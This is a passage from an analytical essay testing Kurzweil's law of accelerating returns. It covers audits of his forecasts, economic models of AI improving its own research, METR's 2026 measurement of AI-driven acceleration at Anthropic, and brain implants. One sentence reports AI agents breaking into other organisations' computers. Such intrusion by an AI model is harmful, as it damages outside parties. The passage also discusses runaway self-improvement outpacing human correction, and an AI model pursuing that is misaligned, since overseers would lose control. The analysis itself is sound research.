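and the points form a straight line on logarithmic axes. But the person who makes the list could produce this pattern without any help from history. People know far more about recent events than about distant ones. Suppose someone lists ten events from the last hundred years, ten from the nine hundred years before that, and ten from the nine thousand before that. The gaps will then shrink in proportion to age even if the true pace of change was constant. A scholar in the year 1500 could have drawn a similar chart, with change speeding up toward 1500.

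Logarithmic axes also make scatter look smaller. Kurzweil's milestones span about eight powers of ten, so a threefold error moves a point by only a sixteenth of the chart's range. The gap between one event and the next also can't be longer than the first event's age, because the next event happened before the present. All the points therefore lie below a diagonal line, whatever events are listed.

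Kurzweil's choice of events adds to the effect. He lists mammals, primates, the superfamily and family that include humans, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens*, and modern humans. Each group contains the next, and the series leads to our own species. A zoologist could make a similar list for a species of bat, from mammals to bats to its family, genus and species, and could conclude that evolution had been accelerating toward that species.

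Kurzweil replies that the line "does not depend on my particular selection of events", because his fifteen lists from other sources show it too. Modis sorted the events on thirteen lists into 28 clusters and found the same progression. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Kurzweil picked events to fit his theory, but a poor one to the problem of hindsight, because everyone who made a list lived in the same period and had the same thin record of the distant past. Combining lists averages out only the errors that differ between them. The lists also aren't fully independent, since two are by Modis himself and others are by specialists in human origins, such as Phillip Tobias and Donald Johanson.

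Kurzweil has a better reply, based on archaeological evidence. He notes that 50,000 years ago, technology changed little over a thousand years. Stone tools survive very well, so if people had changed their methods every few decades, archaeologists would have found the results. Missing records can't explain why nearly identical tools turn up across such long periods. Some acceleration over human history is therefore almost certainly real.

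But this broad fact doesn't establish the law, which concerns the rate of acceleration and its future. To test the law, someone would have to define in advance what counts as a milestone and then wait. Modis found no new milestones at the times exponential growth implied. His attempt was closer to such a test than the chart is, although he too had to judge what counted as a milestone.

### How many of his forecasts came true

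Kurzweil has made many dated predictions, and people often cite their accuracy as evidence for the law. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 in detail. In 2010, he reviewed 147 of these predictions in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Kurzweil judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and only 3 wrong, according to Hines in *More on technological forecasting accuracy*. The first two groups make up the 86 percent accuracy rate he quoted to Fortune in 2017, when he named self-driving cars by 2009 as a miss. "Essentially correct" means a year or two off, according to a passage by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that Dan Luu quotes in a review of futurists' records.

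Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, wanted people with nothing at stake to check the predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, he divided the same chapter into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group, from a website called Youtopia, worked separately. Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, also from the 1999 book. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* explains that volunteers received 105 statements in random order and used the same scale. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

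| Who scored | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The gap between 86 percent and 30 or 42 percent is too wide to be explained by taste alone, and some of it comes from how people count predictions. Kurzweil had earlier divided his predictions for 2009 into 108 statements. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, for a total of 94 percent. Armstrong's list had separate items for the statements that intelligent roads were in use for long-distance travel and that local roads were still mostly conventional. One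 assessor marked the first false and the second true. A single prediction about roads thus scored 50 percent, although the true statement required no foresight.

Vague wording also widened the gap. Readers who commented on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil seems to call something common once it is on sale, whatever its price, while most people mean that they see it often. Readers also disagreed about how to judge predictions that came true late. Kurzweil had predicted that solar power would reach its tipping point around 2010. One reader noted that solar power in Spain became as cheap as grid power in 2012, and thought it unfair to mark such a prediction wrong. The assessors may also have been unaware of some new products.

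Even so, the volunteers' ratings are better evidence than Kurzweil's own, because the volunteers had less reason to be generous. Futurists generally seem to rate their own forecasts highly. Hines reviewed forecasts his own group made in the 1990s and found 66 percent correct and 22 percent essentially correct, a total very close to Kurzweil's.

A score of 30 or 40 percent isn't necessarily bad, because someone who invented detailed statements about life ten years ahead at random would get almost all of them wrong. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing his own predictions. However, his score has not been compared with those of other well-informed people who made equally specific predictions in 1999.

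The drop between 2009 and 2019 matters more for the law, since the law is supposed to make the distant future predictable. Slow computers can't explain much of the drop, because computing was only about three years behind the formula in 2019 if it doubled every 16 months after 2005. Yet most of the products that Kurzweil thought would follow from this computing power had not arrived. He expected people by then to make routine phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into their eyes, and to use virtual environments that they could feel all over their bodies. The volunteers who rated these claims unanimously judged them false.

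His predictions about software were more accurate. One reader of Armstrong's results wrote in 2020 that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, but had correctly expected speech recognition, machine translation and the wide use of neural networks. Neural networks were not an obvious choice in 1999. The carbon nanotube chips that he expected to replace flat silicon had not appeared. This suggests that his forecast for AI deserves more trust than his forecasts of nanobots and merged brains, although the singularity he describes requires all three.

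### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil recalls that when he repeated his forecast for 2029 in his 2005 book, many critics called his timeline too optimistic, or the Singularity impossible. By 2026 his date was no longer extreme. Elon Musk had named an earlier one, and the heads of several AI companies were talking as though the singularity had begun.

Such opinions are weak evidence because people who forecast AI rarely find out soon whether they were right, so they have little chance to improve. Armstrong observes that published predictions about AI range from its being impossible to its being imminent. Company leaders also benefit when others expect their products to surpass people soon.

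The abilities of existing systems are better evidence. Kurzweil reasoned that a machine ready to pass the Turing test in 2029 would need a wide variety of intellectual achievements by 2020. His 2024 book lists winning at *Jeopardy!* and Go, reading medical scans, helping to discover drugs, and the broader abilities of language models such as GPT-4. Models have since become much better at programming and mathematics. They reached this level even though price-performance fell behind his formula, partly because companies spent much more on chips. The 2029 date looks far more plausible than it did in 2005, and it would be rash to rule it out.

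Whether Kurzweil is right depends heavily on which forecast one checks. The Turing test covers only conversation by text, but Kurzweil thinks a machine able to pass it would already be far better than the best humans in most fields. It would even have to hide some of its abilities, because a contestant who instantly solved any mathematical problem would obviously not be human. A machine could therefore fail the test by being too capable, and such a failure would hardly count against his forecast.

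Human-level AI is a harder standard than the Turing test, especially as Kurzweil described it in 2001, when he included the ability to move about in the world. A machine could pass the test and win Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor for him, yet be unable to repair a boiler in an unfamiliar house.

The evidence would clearly favour Kurzweil if, by the end of 2029, experts who questioned a machine at length could not tell it from a person, and the same machine could learn and do any intellectual job about as well as a competent worker, without human correction. If there were still some ordinary intellectual tasks that no system could do, however much time and computing power it had, that would count against him. High exam scores would be weak evidence, because machines already do extremely well on some tests while making mistakes that no person would make.

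Even a clear success would be only modest support for the law of accelerating returns. Suppose the chance of human-level AI by 2029 is 80 percent if the law is true, and 50 percent if it is false but companies keep spending heavily. Someone who started out thinking the law as likely true as false should then raise its probability from 50 percent to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 62 percent

After a failure, the same person should lower their confidence in the law to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29 percent. Although the figures are invented, the imbalance they illustrate is real. The more ways there are to reach human-level AI by 2029 without the law, the less its arrival supports the law, while the failure of a confident prediction always counts against the law.

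A short delay would do little damage to Kurzweil's theory. Computing took 18 years to make the progress that his formula expected in 14. If AI is late in the same proportion, a forecast made in 1999 for 2029 will come true around 2038, and he will have been wrong about the year but broadly right about the trend. It would be much worse for his theory if computing kept doubling every 16 to 20 months through the 2030s but AI stopped improving. His method of dating future advances assumes that a lack of cheap computing is the main thing holding machines back, and that outcome would mean the assumption was wrong.

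## Can AI research speed itself up without limit?

I. J. Good argued that progress in computing would explode once machines did the research themselves instead of helping people do it. David Thorstad replied that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Both effects are real, so the outcome depends on which is stronger. Economists have an equation for comparing them, and in 2026 researchers began to estimate its parameters from AI companies' data.

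### The condition for a runaway

Let A stand for the level of a technology, such as how efficiently AI software uses its chips, and R for the research effort that goes into improving it. Suppose that

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the growth. A lower λ means that researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder research becomes as A grows. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that the same effort produces.

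While people do the research, A can grow at a steady rate only if R^λ rises in proportion to A^β. A then doubles λ/β times each time R doubles. This ratio is called the returns to research, r.

Now suppose AI systems take over all the research. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives

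growth rate of A = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, growth speeds up as the technology improves. If r is below 1, growth slows down, even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

Take β = 1, so that r equals λ, and let the first doubling take one year. With λ = 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. The waiting times add up to

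1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … = 1/(1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7 years

so infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. With λ = 0.8, each doubling takes 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as long as the one before. The table gives the time that each improvement would take.

| Improvement in A | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold (10 doublings) | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| Millionfold (20 doublings) | 101 years | 20 years | 7.2 years |
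| Billionfold (30 doublings) | 424 years | 30 years | 7.6 years |

Kurzweil's basic model belongs in the middle column. Computing power V serves as research effort, and the growth rate of knowledge W is proportional to V/W, so both exponents are 1, and so is r. His plain exponential is exactly on the border between a runaway and a slowdown, and a small change in either exponent would produce one or the other.

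No real technology could follow the last column to the end. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that better software could multiply the effective computing power of AI developers about 10^13 times, or 43 doublings, before it reached physical limits. On the curve with r = 1.2, the technology would reach those limits about a week before the date at which the formula becomes infinite, so they would barely slow progress during the seven and a half years before that date.

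Training delays would matter sooner, because a new leading model takes about three months to train, according to Davidson and colleagues. In the example, the eleventh doubling would take exactly three months and later ones less, so training time would then start to hold progress back unless AI found ways to train models faster or improve them without retraining. The returns to research would probably also fall as software approached its limit.

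### Hyperbolic growth in history

World population grew hyperbolically for a long time, and the reason it stopped is relevant to AI. The hyperbola that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted in 1960 puts the population in year t at about

179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The date in the formula is 13 November 2026. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, not far above the true figure of 6.1 billion, but almost 27 billion for 2020, more than three times the true figure. In November 2026, a little over eight billion people were alive.

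In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) explained why the formula had worked for so long. More people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and those people have still more ideas. In the equation above, R was the number of people, and it rose with A. Kremer tested this against a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted some 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off several populations from one another. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa together, the largest landmass, had the most advanced technology and the densest population. The Americas, Australia and Tasmania followed in order of size, and nobody was left on tiny Flinders Island.

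The feedback broke down in the 1960s. As people grew richer, they had fewer children, and population growth fell from just over 2 percent a year to less than 1 percent. World economic growth slowed too, from about 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent. Technology kept improving, but the gains no longer made the number of researchers grow faster.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Robin Hanson (2000) described the same history as a series of exponential periods instead of a hyperbola. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The acceleration came from the two jumps between these periods. Hanson took these jumps as a weak sign that a third might come within a century and bring doubling times measured in days.

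In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to world output over about 12,000 years. In the median case, output became infinite in 2047, close to Kurzweil's date of 2045. Roodman did not take the infinity literally, and he pointed out that recent growth had been slower than his model predicted. The early data are also very rough, because historians have to infer output largely from guesses about population.

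History gives some support to the idea that growth can reinforce itself for thousands of years, but it also includes a clear case in which such growth stopped. AI could restore the link between income and the number of researchers, because a company can spend its income on chips to run more AI researchers without waiting for the human population to grow.

William Nordhaus (2021) looked for early signs of this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* If computers could replace most other inputs, an economy approaching a singularity should show faster productivity growth, and a rising share of its income should go to owners of capital, especially of information technology. A few indicators were moving in the predicted direction, but most were not, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His data come from before the boom in language models. An intelligence explosion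 could also begin inside a few AI companies before it affected national statistics.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked whether AI able to do most human work could raise economic growth about tenfold, to around 30 percent a year. The main argument in favour was that AI workers can multiply quickly and restore the feedback that Kremer described. They considered nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was unjustified.

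### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own development. It could write better software, design better chips, or run the robots and factories that make more chips. They expect companies to automate these in that order, because software research takes place entirely on computers that AI companies already own, while chip production involves mines, construction sites and many kinds of physical work.

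| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50 percent | 10^13 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to bring a new technology into production | 65 percent | 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80 percent | 10^5 times |

Capturing all of the sun's energy from space would add another factor of 10^9 to the last row. The chances assume that AI has already taken over the work and that neither regulation nor conflict interferes. Because the loops reinforce one another, Davidson and colleagues estimate a 75 percent chance that software and chip technology together would accelerate, and a 90 percent chance for all three together.

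The fastest loop is thus the least likely to keep accelerating. If software is enough by itself, AI could improve enormously within months, before any new factory opened. This scenario is the closest to what Good described. If all three loops are necessary, people would see the explosion coming as new mines and factories were built.

The 50 percent for software reflects how little anyone knows about r. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from earlier work by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and estimates from Epoch AI of 0.8 to 3.5 for several areas of software. The range of 0.4 to 3.6 is compatible with almost any view of the singularity. With β at 1 and a first doubling of one year, an r of 3.6 would fit all the doublings into about 14 months, while with an r of 0.4 the tenth doubling alone would take 42 years.

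The estimate for chips is higher. According to Davidson and colleagues, each doubling of all research inputs has brought about five doublings of computing speed per dollar. This is consistent with the finding by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research on chips has become much less productive. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times. Dividing 21 by 4.2 gives an r of 5.

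Each doubling of transistor counts took more work than the last, but the extra work was small compared with the improvement. If effort had risen as fast as the technology improved, progress would have accelerated sharply. *From Grind to Grasp (2026)* makes the more general point that improvements can arrive faster even as they require more and more work.

The chip figure includes the contribution of laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, but AI would at first supply only the thinking. Davidson and colleagues expect the return to thinking alone to be lower, though probably still above 1.

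### A calculation with current data

The simple model assumes that twice as much software efficiency means twice as much research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replace this assumption with two separate links. Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. A runaway then requires that

r × (research gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained from better software) > 1

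They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. For r they use 1, because both the efficiency of AI software and the effort that goes into improving it had roughly tripled each year. For the last factor they use 6.5, which means that multiplying software efficiency by e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points to the score. The missing factor must therefore be above

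1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

so each extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. To reach the threshold, Anthropic's researchers would have to get 15 percent more done simply by switching from one to the other.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

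ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or 9 percent per point. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the true gain was probably lower still. Their conclusion is that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but that it was getting stronger.

The calculation is very sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, r becomes ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold falls from 15 percent to 7 percent, so the same 9 percent would be enough for a runaway. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower r. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the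 co-authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even if AI research did start to speed itself up, the acceleration could stop early. If AI learns to improve only some of the processes involved in training, Amdahl's law applies, and progress soon stalls until something improves the others. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. Some parts of the software also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already runs at half a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

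In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot soon picks every apple within its reach, and people have to pick the rest. A more capable model is a taller robot, so each new release could bring a burst of discoveries that tails off before the next release. Measurements taken just after a release would therefore show a large acceleration that might be gone a few months later.

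A harder limit may come from the chips. Evidence that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that new algorithms help more at large scale than at small scale. In an extreme version that they describe, capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is the computing power used for training. If A is smaller than T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A exceeds T, they do nothing until someone adds more chips. With T fixed, capability never rises above T². In such a world, the software loop could not run away by itself however clever AI researchers became, and an explosion would have to wait for the slower loops that improve and produce chips.

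Nobody knows how close the real world is to this extreme. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale simply because they kept getting more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, developers would have more reason to look for algorithms that save computing power.

Runaway improvement might also remain limited to some abilities, a possibility Chalmers left open. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term AI is more likely to get rapidly better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, than to accelerate across all abilities.

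### Inside Anthropic

The best measurement so far comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team examined test scores for released and unreleased models, reviewed data on staff and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees.

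In August, before the results came out, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less definite in a private version of the same document, where it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might well be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

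Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

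METR published its own estimate on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this, and METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR did not think they could account for how long it had lasted, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

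The estimate depends on how one analyses the tests. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different methods, and 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on work in general. But further automation could make METR's figure too low within months.

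Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the support for the 80 percent. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the research, though it was hard to determine by how much.

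Anthropic had reasons both to exaggerate the acceleration and to play it down. It was about to sell shares to the public, and fast progress attracts investors, but a twofold acceleration would trigger the company's own safety commitments. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgement that the public August document "overall understates" the acceleration. It adds that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. An outside group with access to private data is a better source than the company alone, even if the public has to take much of its judgement on trust.

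Several other figures that people cite are weaker evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day by mid-2026 as in 2024. If METR is right that overall progress doubled, most of that extra code did not turn into faster progress. In informal polls in October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff had given them little thought and because speeding up one person's work is different from speeding up the company. A review of an earlier survey by METR (2026) had already criticised the small sample, the wording of the questions and people's poor ability to estimate such gains.

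People also still direct the research. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes METR's caution that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help. The model with r assumes that AI does all the research, which was not yet the case at Anthropic.

### From twice as fast to a runaway

Doubling the pace of progress may require much faster researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out in three steps how much faster they would need to be. She works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic.

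First, progress comes from both software and chips. Suppose each has supplied half of it in the past, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Software must then improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of two to three.

Second, software research needs experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the pace of progress rises with the square root of the researchers' work. Improving software two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much work.

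Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of work must keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that after several months of faster progress, researchers would need a roughly tenfold speed-up. That is close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported in the October polls.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because her result is very sensitive to modest changes in the assumptions. If researchers' work counted for two-thirds of software progress instead of half, a threefold improvement would take 5.2 times as much work instead of nine times as much. The argument is better evidence of how strong the bottlenecks are. If she is right, making every researcher ten times as fast only doubled the company's progress.

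Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion about AI that can build its own successors, and thinks it would probably go very badly for humanity. Both accept that this extrapolation could fail. According to Cunningham and colleagues, forecasters had expected something slower. In a survey published in August 2025, experts put the median chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029 at 20 percent, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, put it at 8 percent.

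A single doubling in the pace of progress does not show whether the acceleration compounds. Suppose two companies introduce AI researchers and both double their pace. At the first, r is above 1, and the pace rises to 2.4 times the original pace a year later, then to 3 times. At the second, r is below 1, and the pace falls back to 1.8 times the original, then to 1.6. Their records look the same in the year of the doubling. METR's result shows that AI probably adds a great deal of research effort at Anthropic, but it does not show which of these two companies Anthropic resembles.

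METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further gains over the next 12 months, which favours the first. But its researchers had changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and had little confidence in this conclusion. Companies may also notice new limits only when they run into them.

The 9 percent calculated by Cunningham and colleagues is an average over more than a year, so it does not contradict METR's findings. The latest gain could be larger. If research effort doubled between two models, as the staff polls suggest, the gain would pass the threshold of 15 percent per point as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points more than the older one (ln 2 / 0.154 ≈ 4.5). With a gap of ten points, the gain would be only 7 percent per point. The real increase in research effort was probably well below a doubling, since staff probably overstate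 their productivity and experiments still limit what they can do with it.

Much of this evidence also comes from one organization, METR, which carried out the study of Anthropic and employs Cotra and two of the economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, including the paper's lead author. Their results are therefore not fully independent, though the researchers disagree openly on some points and publish their uncertainty.

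### The measurement that would settle it

The most important number is how much extra research a company gets from a slightly more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence for it, because existing studies compare people who use AI with people who do not. A better experiment would give similar research teams the same budget and computing power, and randomly assign them an older or a newer model. After a few months, the company could compare how much each group had improved the efficiency of its software. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether the gain per point of capability was rising towards the threshold or falling.

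Companies would also have to find out how much progress researchers can make without more chips. They could randomly assign teams different amounts of staff and computing power, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of human labour in such a trial, or asking managers to estimate how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Asking managers is cheap, but it has the same weakness as the staff polls.

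A more direct test is whether each equal gain in capability takes less time than the last while the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. If it does, AI alone is driving the acceleration. No company is likely to freeze its spending to run this test, so analysts would have to subtract the effect of new chips and staff. A shortage of electricity or money could provide a natural experiment by stopping growth in the supply of chips. If progress kept accelerating anyway, that would be very strong evidence for a software explosion. If progress slowed too, Good's explosion would depend on the production of more chips.

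Capability tests must also keep up with the models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported from METR's evaluations of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. When a model gets nearly everything right on a test, its successor can't score much higher, so progress may appear to slow even while it is speeding up.

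Companies already have much of the necessary data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software becomes more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in computing for internal coding is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the research budget it represents. An increase from 0.01 to 1 percent would hardly affect the calculation, while one from 0.5 to 50 percent would change it greatly. In November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would, within weeks, publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing.

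## Would merging or market incentives keep superintelligence on humanity's side?

If AI research starts to speed itself up, people will have little time to correct machines with the wrong goals. Kurzweil expects that people will merge with the machines and that customers will reject harmful ones, and he expects both to help. By late 2026 there was some evidence on both, from brain implants in a few dozen patients and from a year in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

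### The first machines would have no human attached

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and brain–computer connections only in the 2030s, so machines as capable as people would exist for some years before people could merge with them. A later merger would not correct any bad goals those machines already had, and it would not be the reason for any good ones.

If the first brain implants that really extend thinking arrive in 2035, computing will have become about 23 times cheaper since 2029, at Kurzweil's doubling time of sixteen months. If AI begins to accelerate its own research in those years, the machines could improve by much more than that. Merging can protect people from the first superintelligence only if implants arrive sooner than Kurzweil expects or superintelligence arrives later.

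### Brain implants in late 2026

Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, operated on its first patient in January 2024. Reuters reported that 12 people had the implant in September 2025 and that the trials had 21 participants by January 2026. In November the company announced more than 30 participants and permission from the US Food and Drug Administration for its first pivotal trial, a late-stage trial whose results can support a request to sell a device. The implant is still experimental, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. In July 2024, Musk had predicted that a thousand people would have one by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*.

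Going from 12 people to 30 in 14 months is a doubling about every eleven months. At that rate, everyone on Earth would have an implant in the early 2050s, less than a decade after Kurzweil's date of 2045. But regulators decide how many people may join a trial, and all the participants so far have serious medical conditions. Their willingness to have brain surgery is weak evidence that healthy people would agree to it.

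Neuralink's device records neurons in the part of the brain that controls movement, and software turns the signals into commands. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which draws on the company's own publications, reports that participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. One has fed himself with a robotic arm, and a medical student uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. Using another group's implant, a participant typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6 percent of them wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. A man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, has used a speech implant from the University of California, Davis, for two years without researchers present. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he works full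 time.

The devices are also becoming easier to use. In an October post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Neuralink said some users now spend ten minutes a week recalibrating the software instead of ten minutes a day. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, is more interested in whether the devices work reliably every day than in whether they can read brain signals at all.

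All this greatly helps people who cannot move or speak, but it does not make anyone more intelligent. CHIP Polska's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes a prototype that is the nearest thing to a merger. One participant uses his implant to give orders to Grok, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a computer. Grok remains a separate system, and he instructs it much as other people do with a keyboard. Neuralink has published no figures on the prototype's speed or reliability.

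### Ten bits per second

A faster connection may not help much if the brain itself is slow. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human thought and action run at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

One of their examples is a skilled typist who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

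2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Finger movement might be what limits the rate, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards took in about 18 bits per second.

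The same conversion makes it possible to compare implants with healthy people.

| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing with an implant, Scientific American's example | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing with a Neuralink implant, fastest reported | 40 | 3.3 |
| Speech implant cited by Zheng and Meister | 62 | 5.2 |
| Skilled typing by hand | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's cursor record | not applicable | 11.3 |
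| Comfortable pace for a spoken presentation | 160 | 13 |

Neuralink's cursor record, announced in October 2026, measures how well a user selects targets on a screen, so it is only roughly comparable with the figures for English text. Healthy people using a mouse manage 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Tesla Mag. Neuralink says its record beats most of them, though ETV Bharat notes that nobody has checked this independently. Implants seem to be catching up with the hand, as one would expect if the brain sets the limit.

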